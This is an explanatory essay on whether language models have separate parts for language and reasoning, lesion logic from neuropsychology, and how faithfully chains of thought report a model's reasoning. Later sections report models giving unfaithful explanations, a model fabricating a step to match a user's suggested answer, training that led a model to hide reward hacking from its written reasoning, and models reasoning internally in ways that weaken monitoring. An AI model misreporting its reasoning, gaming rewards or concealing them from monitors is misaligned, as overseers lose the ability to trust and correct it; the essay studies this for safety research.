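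*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing should not be expected to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. The labels in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* serve this purpose, but they did not work in every architecture. When the experts shared attention heads, as in standard mixture-of-experts models, the 1B Llama model specialised as intended, but the 3B Llama model and a 1.7B SmolLM2 model did not.

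### Larger models

Giving each expert its own attention heads solved this problem in a model with 3 billion weights, but AlKhamissi and colleagues have not demonstrated the design in a larger one. Current frontier models are far bigger and reason at much greater length, which would give an expert more opportunity to take on work outside its label. It is also unknown whether the small loss of accuracy would grow or disappear with scale.

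Translation into programs has not been compared with leading reasoning models. Wong and colleagues expect these models to do better than Llama without a separate engine, but also to write better programs, so the benefit of adding the engine could shrink or grow.

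## How far the comparison with the brain holds

Much of the case for separate language and reasoning parts in models is based on a method of inference from research on brain damage. Researchers disable some of a model's neurons, find that one ability fails while another survives, and conclude that the two depend on different parts of the model. Psychologists have argued for decades about when this inference is valid for people, and some of the strongest objections came from experiments on artificial neural networks.

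### What a double dissociation can show

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients whose memory failed in opposite ways, a pattern called a double dissociation. HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. Most psychologists at the time believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM's case was consistent with this view, since the later stage could fail on its own, but KF's case persuaded psychologists to look for another route into long-term memory.

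HM's case alone would have been weak evidence for separate systems, because one task may demand more than the other. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that a person with a damaged knee may walk normally but have trouble running, although both use the same knee.

Even two opposite dissociations can come from a single system. This could happen if performance on one task withstands moderate damage but collapses under heavier damage, while performance on the other declines steadily.

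| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (moderate damage) | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B (severe damage) | 10% | 25% |

In the table, patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2 and patient B does the reverse, but A outperforms B on both tasks. These results don't show that the tasks rely on separate systems, because B has only lost more of the same system. Davies, following the psychologist Tim Shallice, explains that inferring separate systems requires comparing the patients with each other. A has to outperform B on one task, and B has to outperform A on the other.

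Han and colleagues' ablations meet this stricter standard. Models without their language neurons did worse at language, and better at reasoning, than models without their reasoning neurons. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot explain that. But Davies's main point is that no pattern of damage proves that two abilities have separate parts. A pattern supports that conclusion only if separate parts explain it better than the alternatives do.

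### Double dissociations without modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) offers one alternative. It concerns people who have trouble reading after brain damage. One patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. A natural explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

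Plaut found the same pattern in a network with no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, which Bullinaria describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network learned to read 40 words by turning letters into features of the word's meaning, and then turning the meaning into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units, connected to the meaning units in a loop, helped it settle on the right meaning. Both kinds of word used the loop and the direct connections from the letters, but concrete words had more features and so relied more on the loop, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Damage to the loop therefore mainly harmed concrete words, and damage to the direct connections mainly harmed abstract ones.

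Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that connected letters directly to meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more. Damage to the same set of connections could therefore produce either half of a double dissociation. But their standard was lenient, because they set no minimum for the difference between the two kinds of word.

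Without such a minimum, random variation could produce many of the opposite cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point about another network, in which the apparent dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network, a few will seem selectively impaired in each direction. This is a reason to be cautious about striking individual patients, and part of why brain scans are valuable as independent evidence.

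Bullinaria argues that many of these results occur only in small networks, where a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. In larger networks, which spread processing over many units, random damage produced only single dissociations, and regular and frequent items were lost last. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but sees the disagreement as mostly about the word "module", since the two damaged locations contributed differently to the two kinds of word.

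These objections apply only partly to large language models. Han and colleagues' dissociation is an average over many pairs of tasks and appears in all six models, so it is not a rare extreme result. Bullinaria's finding about size is less reassuring than it may seem, because it concerns random damage, whereas Han and colleagues deliberately chose the most influential neurons.

Plaut's explanation, that two abilities use the same parts to different degrees, is harder to dismiss. It doesn't fit the top language neurons well, since removing them barely affected performance on reasoning tasks. But those neurons are a tiny share of the model, and the overlap between domains grew as the researchers included less important neurons. The most specialised neurons could exist alongside a much larger system that both abilities use to different degrees.

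### A transistor for Donkey Kong

A computer chip is a useful check on these methods because engineers already know how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console, removed each transistor in turn, and tested whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

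Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has transistors for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits. A game may happen to need one of these operations, but the transistor's importance for that game would probably not carry over to others.

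Han and colleagues tested whether their results carry over to other tasks, where neurons specific to one task should have had little effect. The neurons they identified also mattered for other tasks in the same domain, which is good evidence that they do something more general. This evidence is somewhat weaker for language, because several of the language tasks were close variants of one another.

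Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Minimal pairs come closer to this than whole games do, because the two inputs in a pair differ in only one way. But an accurate list of the neurons a model needs for arithmetic would still not explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording regard locating a function as only the beginning of understanding it.

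### Where models differ from brains

Unlike S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, a text model can receive a problem only as text. If the parts that process the text fail completely, the model will fail every reasoning test even if its reasoning parts are intact. A correct inference can also go unnoticed if damage prevents the model from producing the words to express it.

Language models usually need language to read a question and answer it, so a model's failure to reason after losing language entirely is not evidence against separate parts for language and reasoning. If reasoning survives an ablation, the model must have kept enough language to understand the question, so the result cannot be as strong as the evidence from severe aphasia. Models that also accept images could receive a visual puzzle without words, which would remove part of the problem, though most would still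 answer in text.

Brain regions also differ from sets of neurons in a model because a brain region is a continuous piece of tissue, and researchers can check its location independently of the task. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, required the two patients to have damage in different places. In a model, a neuron's position within its layer doesn't matter, because shuffling the neurons along with their connections wouldn't change any output. The "language neurons" are scattered through the model and form a group only because researchers selected them.

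A search over more than a million neurons could probably find different sets for almost any two groups of tasks with different answers. Low overlap between sets is therefore weaker evidence of separation than two separate regions in a brain scan. The ablations on new tasks matter more, because selecting neurons for one task does not guarantee that they will affect another.

A stroke can destroy two unrelated systems because they lie side by side, but an ablation removes exactly the neurons that researchers choose, even when those neurons are scattered. An ablated model's weights also don't change to make up for the loss, whereas S.A.'s brain had 33 years to adapt. Davies notes that inferences from patients assume that damage removes parts of the mind without creating new ones, and ablated models satisfy this assumption better than people do.

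However, a single neuron in a model may serve several functions, and ablating it reveals only the functions that researchers test. Han and colleagues tested 46 tasks, none of which involved writing a poem or recalling a historical date. A neuron that affects only grammar in these tests may still serve other functions.

### Separate neurons and Fodor's modules

"Module" can mean something much stronger than a set of neurons with its own function. Bullinaria explains that for the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and *informationally encapsulated*, meaning it cannot draw on most of what the rest of the mind knows. Visual illusions are a standard example. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length, because that knowledge doesn't reach the system that judges length by eye. Davies treats Fodor's properties as a cluster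 that a part of the mind can have to varying degrees. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart defined modules without requiring any of these properties.

A trained model cannot have innate modules, since its weights start out random. The transformer architecture does not encapsulate anything either, because all its parts read from the same state. The neurons for grammar therefore have access to any information the model has computed about physics or people's feelings. Training could still produce a kind of encapsulation if it made those neurons respond only to the grammatical information in the state.

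To show that one domain is encapsulated from another, researchers would have to change information in one and check whether processing in the other stays the same. Finding separate neurons for each is not enough. Bertolazzi and colleagues did something similar to this test when they pushed a model's state towards "plausible" and found that its judgments of logical validity changed. Logic in those models was therefore not encapsulated from world knowledge, whether or not it had its own neurons. People also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so this result doesn't make models less like people. It does mean that "modular", as Han and colleagues use it, describes which neurons matter for a task, and that we can infer little from it about what information those neurons use.

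### Is modularity a general principle?

Han and colleagues conclude that if brains and language models both separate language from several kinds of reasoning, modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems "tend to be organized". Similarly, the fact that birds and bats evolved wings separately suggests that wings are a good solution to the problem of flight.

The comparison does help with the question of whether specialisation depends on a need to save energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it can save energy by keeping most neurons inactive during any given task. Some neuroscientists have suggested that specialised regions exist for this reason. Training does not penalise a language model for using more neurons, so if models specialise anyway, specialisation can arise without a need to save energy.

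Han and colleagues propose that different abilities rely on separate neurons because sharing them could cause interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may need to rule out suspects by logic, work out their motives, and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of this at once, the different kinds of information might corrupt one another. Sharing neurons could also cause interference during learning, because a change that improves the model's grasp of physics could damage what it has learned about people.

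This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study did not measure interference, and separate neurons are not the only protection against it. A model can also keep information apart along perpendicular directions that use the same units. This can even protect learning. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. One training step on that input changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \delta\, x^\top,$$

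where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\delta$ describes how the layer's output affects the error. For a different input $x'$, the output then changes by $-\eta\,\delta\,(x \cdot x')$, which is zero if $x$ and $x'$ are perpendicular. Learning about physics would leave this layer's response to social problems unchanged, although both use all the same weights. The protection is less complete in a feed-forward block, where the model applies a non-linear function to each neuron and so mixes whatever information the neuron holds. Interference might therefore explain separate neurons there, but researchers would need to show it.

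A different explanation is that the training text already comes in distinct kinds, such as computer code, arithmetic exercises and novels, which differ in vocabulary, layout and subject. A neuron that helps predict the next number in a column of sums is seldom useful in a novel, so training could tune different neurons to different kinds of text even if sharing them would do no harm. The result might look like modularity, as Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different parts of their vision illustrates. Each can see what the other cannot, which is a double dissociation, but they have damage to different areas of one continuous map. A model's neurons might form a similar map of the kinds of text it learned from.

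Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The similarity of the prompts accounted for only part of the grouping that Han and colleagues found. GPT-2 learned from varied web pages but showed little division between kinds of reasoning, so varied text alone is not enough. However, GPT-2 was very small and may have lacked the capacity to develop such a division.

Both explanations could be partly right, but they predict different results for a model that learned arithmetic only from stories about people. If interference causes the separation, arithmetic and social reasoning should still end up in different neurons, perhaps even more clearly, because the model would often use both at once. If the separation arises because the two usually appear in different kinds of text, it should shrink.

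The analogy with wings is also weaker because language models learn from text that human brains produced, whereas bats did not learn to fly by copying birds. If people's separate ways of reasoning leave different traces in what they write, a model could learn the division from those traces. Han and colleagues rightly emphasise that training and evolution are very different processes, but that does not make their outcomes independent. They also cite a vision network that learned to recognise faces and objects and developed a separate part for each. That network did not learn from human writing, so it is better evidence for a general tendency to develop separate parts, though its training images also came in two distinct kinds.

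Little evidence so far suggests that separation makes a model more capable. Han and colleagues point out that some people process language on the right side of the brain with no apparent impairment, which suggests that its usual position on the left is not essential to intelligence. Comparing models can similarly test whether modularity is essential. Of the six models they studied, OLMo 2 32B had the sharpest separation but reached the required accuracy on the fewest tasks, 35 of 46. Qwen2.5 72B reached it on all 46, with slightly less separation than average. Six models are too few to establish a trend, and the separation figure for OLMo is based on fewer tasks, but a claim that intelligent systems need modularity would require evidence that models with sharper separation are more capable.

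### The argument that language models cannot think

Others have used the same neuroscience to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about AI. In November 2025, the writer Benjamin Riley published an essay in The Verge, which Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* excerpted. It attracted wide attention, and a US federal court cited it within days. Its central argument has three steps:

1. Large language models are models of language.
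2. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
3. So there is little reason to expect that better models of language will think as well as people do.

Step 2 is a fair summary of the brain research, at least for adults. But "language" means different things in the first two steps. In step 1 it means the text models learn from, and in step 2 it means the work of the brain's language network, which converts between words and meanings. People use far more than that network when they write. A proof records the results of mathematical reasoning, and a detective novel depends on its author's understanding of motives and physical evidence.

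Learning to predict such text does not limit a system to what the language network does. To continue the sentence about Ben and the keys with "box", a model has to keep track of where the keys went. To continue "86 + 15 =" correctly, it must have memorised the answer or have some way to calculate it. Training rewards the right prediction however the model arrives at it. This does not guarantee that the model will learn to reason, but the brain research does not rule it out. If Han and colleagues are right that models have different neurons for language and reasoning, models are not just artificial language networks.

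*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, argues that text can carry information about reasoning even if different brain regions handle language and reasoning. Riley relies on Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, who wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the reply argues that a reflection must share structure with what it reflects. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that models can reason with the information in the text. The reply's evidence for that is a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked out the likely subject of a parody paper whose content words had all been replaced with "chicken". The parody is famous, so Claude may have encountered descriptions of it in training.

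Mathematics provides much better evidence. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, could not have come from the training text, because no earlier proof existed. Fluent wording could not have hidden a gap either, since Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Riley described language models as tools that "emulate the communicative function of language" without the separate process of reasoning. Such a tool would have helped little with this proof, even alongside a mathematician.

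The proof does not refute everything Riley claims. In reply to critics, Riley made the narrower claim that scaling up linguistic data will not be enough. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, so the success of these models does not show that predicting text would have been enough. Riley also argues that people have practical knowledge they cannot easily put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. *The Larger Language Mistake* replies that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding involves, but knowing this is not the same as being able to ride. Finally, Riley doubts that models could overturn a scientific worldview, because they have no reason to become dissatisfied with it. A proof within existing mathematics does not settle whether they could.

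Riley is also right that fluent language is poor evidence of thought. GPT-2 did well on the grammar tasks that Han and colleagues gave it but failed almost all the reasoning tasks.

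## What written reasoning can tell us about a model's thinking

A model can also answer correctly but write a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached the answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is how many people learn to add at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model had used a different method.

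### How the model added 36 and 59

The researchers traced the answer back through the model's features and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activated features for a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated features for a total ending in 5.

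The last digit narrows the answer to 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest of these to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer, so the model doesn't need to carry a digit.

The written explanation is a valid way to check the answer, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who carries the one might make more mistakes on 36 + 59 than on 31 + 24, which needs no carrying. The model's method has the same margin for error on both sums.

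The last-digit features also work in text that contains no explicit sum. To complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the features affect what the model writes.

Other models also seem to add by methods that don't resemble carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by combining rotations. Last digits provide a simple example of the principle. If the ten digits sit around a clock face, 36 degrees apart, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. Goodfire's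 *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model can also use to work out which month comes six months after August.

Anthropic suggests that Claude's explanation did not match its calculation because models learn to explain arithmetic and to do it in different ways. A model can learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote. No text describes how to add within the model's own layers, so it has to develop a method during training. When Claude wrote its explanation, it could still have used the internal states from the calculation through attention, but its training had probably done little to reward describing them.

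### What separate or shared parts would imply

If a model has one set of parts for reasoning and another for composing sentences, the language parts write its explanation from whatever information reaches them. Where information is missing, they can fill the gap with what people usually write. The addition example fits this account, and so does the evidence that models use largely different neurons for arithmetic and grammar. If the same parts did both jobs, writing about a step would involve much of the same processing as taking it, so the text should be closer to the reasoning.

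However, the addition example fits shared parts almost as well. The model probably used the same last-digit features to write that 6 and 9 make 15 that had helped it reach 95. If so, it described a carry that never took place even though its explanation and its calculation shared those features.

Text can also be informative about how a system reaches its answer when separate parts handle language and reasoning. In one of the systems that Wong and colleagues built, a language model writes code that an entirely separate engine runs, and that code determines the answer.

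Ordinary models can do something similar because every token they write becomes part of their input. Suppose a model has to work out (4 + 5) × 3 and first writes that 4 + 5 = 9. The 9 enters at the bottom layer, so the parts of the model that do arithmetic can use it, even if different parts chose the words around it. If someone changes the 9 to an 8 and the model then answers 24 instead of 27, it calculated its answer from the written number.

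But the model may not need the written 9. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could complete this calculation without writing any steps, by using internal features for 9 as an intermediate result. A model that can do this might read the written 9 back or ignore it, and identifying the neurons that handle language would not show which it does.

A chain of thought can therefore have two roles. It can be *working memory*, which holds results that the model uses later, and it can be a *report* to the reader of what produced the answer. A report is *faithful* if it is correct. A chain of thought can work well as memory without being a faithful report, and vice versa.

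### A false step that the model used

In an example from Anthropic's study, a model's written text served as memory but misreported how the model got a number. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. It could then multiply 0.8 by 5 to get 4.

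When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought ended at the new number. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the square root of 64, and a different suggestion did not change the result.

The same model therefore wrote a faithful step for one problem and an unfaithful step for another. Its parts were presumably arranged the same way both times, so their arrangement cannot explain the difference. Faithfulness seems to have depended on whether the model could do the calculation.

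These are a few chosen examples, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. At the time, researchers needed hours to understand the circuits for prompts of a few dozen words. Most research on reasoning text uses a quicker method: researchers change the text or the question and see what happens to the answer.

### Cutting, editing and hinting

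Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's chain of thought at different points and made it answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, having the full chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. They also inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there, and this too affected some tasks much more than others.

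If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the text was serving at least partly as working memory. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the missing text, but the text may still have been accurate, because the model could have gone through the same steps internally. Editing also shares a weakness with zeroing a neuron. It gives the model text it would rarely write itself, and the model may respond to how unusual that text is as well as to the missing information.

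Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning accurately reports how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

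This is good evidence that chains of thought often leave out something that affected the answer, but it does not show that the rest of the text was false or unused. A model might have compared the options much as it described, with the hint changing which one it chose. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broad set of tests for *monitorability*, which is how well a reader, usually another model, can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because text can omit a great deal and still reveal what the reader is looking for. According to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain of thought was far more informative than looking only at actions and final outputs, and models that reasoned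 at greater length were easier to monitor.

Chen and colleagues had found that chains of thought omitting the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. The two findings are compatible, because giving a model more room to reason may reveal more overall, while a long chain of thought on any one question may only mean that the question was hard or that the model was working to justify a conclusion.

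### Tokens with no content

A chain of thought can also improve an answer when its text contains no reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measured how well GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, answers with no written reasoning. The researchers then added a count (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question. The table gives the starting score and the change in percentage points, corrected for guessing.

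| Counting tokens | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Strategic scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −14.2 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +3.7 | −10.4 |
| 500 | +12.4 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | +2.7 | −7.5 |

Counting to 500 raised the mathematics score by 12.4 points, although the numbers were unrelated to the problems. Counting helped less in science, and even a short count made the model worse at the scheming task, which has numerical answers. The model did not improve on three other tests, but it had little room to, since it had scored 99% or more on them before the researchers added any tokens.

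The gains may arise because a transformer runs all its layers at every position. Each extra token gives the model another place to process the question, and attention can combine the results when the model answers. But the researchers fixed the counting tokens in advance, so these tokens could not carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. They let the model do more work in parallel but not take more steps in sequence. Writing an intermediate result, such as the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3, allows both.

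Not every model can use meaningless tokens. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots and found no improvement. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites later research by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens worked in place of a chain of thought on some tasks. Arthur also notes that reasoning text can still help when it is garbled or switches between languages.

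A model's accuracy can therefore rise when it writes more, even if the words are irrelevant. To show that the content matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the length roughly the same, as in the experiments with inserted mistakes.

### Training can change the text

Researchers have also changed how much a model's reasoning text reveals through further training, without redesigning the model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, Google's scoring put pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. During the run, the model's solutions showed more signs of *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), but its use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of reward hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

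In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the change, rather than more training alone. The experiment did not examine the model's internals. But further training seems mostly to preserve a model's circuits, so a wholesale reorganisation of language and reasoning is unlikely to explain the change.

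Training can also make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought has high *mutual information* with its output. If $C$ is the chain of thought and $Y$ the output, the mutual information is

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the text and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model gives one of two answers equally often, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Text that always reveals which answer is coming has a mutual information of 1 bit, and text that gives no clue has none.

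The researchers tested this training on three models whose reasoning text had deliberately been made less informative by earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. In models that hadn't had the earlier training, it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer. But high mutual information doesn't guarantee a faithful report. In the cosine example, anyone who read that the model was about to multiply 0.8 by 5 could have predicted its answer but would have been wrong about where the 0.8 came from.

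These experiments weaken the case for judging how reliable a model's text is directly from its internal organisation. Even if researchers knew exactly how much a model's language and reasoning parts overlap, they would still need to know how its developers had trained it to write.

### Reasoning length and human effort

If a model uses its chain of thought to solve problems, harder problems should require more of it. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They compared how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote with how long people took to answer, using seven kinds of reasoning task. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer, both between types of task and within each type. Five other models gave similar results.

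Arthur extended the comparison to abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the study's 160 problems. For each problem, they read the beginning and end of a short story and chose one of two accounts of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during the performance, not that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

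Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length statistically. The remaining correlation between a model's token counts and people's response times was positive for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. At 0.55, token counts account for about 30% of the variation in response times that problem length does not explain.

The models also tended to fail on the same problems as people. Participants chose correctly 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing.

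Arthur argues that abduction is a stricter test than deduction. A model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it recognises one, without searching any harder for the answer. Stories have no logical form that signals their difficulty, but they may contain other signals. For example, a model could write more only because it is uncertain between two almost equally plausible hypotheses.

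It is also unclear how much the match depends on training models to reason. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur prompted to think step by step, and 0.33 for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Randomness in the text also affects the results. When Arthur averaged the length over 25 runs, at a setting that allowed more varied text, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

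Arthur cites critics of the original study who doubt that such correlations reveal a shared method of reasoning. Some also question whether the length of the text measures effort at all. The first objection seems right, because almost any process that continues until it reaches a confident answer will take longer on harder problems. Arthur does not claim that people and models use the same mechanism.

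The correlations are more useful as evidence about working memory. They suggest that models use the extra text to do extra work, but they aren't evidence about the text's content. In principle, a model that counted higher on harder problems could produce the same correlations.

Unfaithful chains of thought show that a model's explanation differs from the process behind its answer, but they don't show which parts of the model carried out that process. A system with separate reasoning parts could report accurately on what they do, and a system that reasoned with its language parts could still fail to mention a hint it used. Arthur suggests that chains of thought may be unfaithful because the real thinking in models is non-linguistic, as it is in people, but this doesn't follow from the evidence.

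### Solving problems without visible reasoning

By late 2026, the most capable models needed written reasoning for fewer problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working, using the estimated time a strong competition student would need as the measure of difficulty. According to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the limit was about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

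*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a wider range of tasks and gave a similar but less certain answer. Its best guess was that, without written reasoning, Astra would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, which left too few hard tasks to find its limit, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This gave an estimate of about 19 minutes on the tasks with short answers. The estimate was 2.5 hours without the imaginary tests, and about 9 minutes when the researchers instead left out the tests Astra had almost perfected.

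The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but the individual results are striking. Astra followed chains of ten lookups, in which each result determines where to look next, with perfect accuracy and without writing down the intermediate results. Unless it found a shortcut, the model must have passed each result to the next step internally.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models did better without written reasoning when their base model had a lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text more accurately. Improvements in the main phase of training may therefore make written reasoning less necessary, even if developers never aim for that. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for this relationship and asks all leading developers to publish theirs.

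Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. According to a press report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once. The loop can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom without the model writing a token, which removes one of the main reasons a model would need text as working memory.

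OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both this ability and reasoning without text "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that the information chains of thought provide might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

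AISI's tests of new models offer similar evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) states that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. This makes methods for reading a model's internal states more important, because they do not depend on what the model writes.

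A model that reasons without writing text may still be using language internally, much as a person can think in words without speaking. It could use its representations of grammar and word meaning to solve a problem before it writes anything. Astra's results show that a model can do a great deal of reasoning without text as working memory, but they do not show whether the parts that do this reasoning are separate from the parts that handle language.

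Written reasoning is still necessary. Without it, Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which combine a sudoku-like grid with arithmetic. It solved only about half of the KenKen puzzles that take a person around 15 to 30 seconds. Both kinds of puzzle often require trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails, which is much easier when the attempts can be written down.

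## Turning internal activity into words

When a model works something out without writing it down, its internal state is the only record of its reasoning. Researchers have several ways to translate that state into text, and developers increasingly depend on them. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now favoured research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

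One reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Another was that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation tools, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

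### From single words to answers

The simplest method, the *logit lens*, converts a middle layer's state into words as if it came from the last layer. The translation study used this method to find the English word "apple" in Llama 3's intermediate layers.

The logit lens works best if middle layers represent words the same way the last layer does, but they may not. The newer *Jacobian lens* allows for this difference by estimating how small changes to a middle layer's state affect later processing, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest estimates. In their tests, this version more reliably picked out the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

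A lens produces a list of tokens, which may be enough to show the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3 but not a more complicated thought. Researchers therefore also use a second language model, a *verbalizer*, to describe the state in sentences. One method, Patchscopes, inserts the state into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and has the verbalizer continue the text. Another, LatentQA, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about states.

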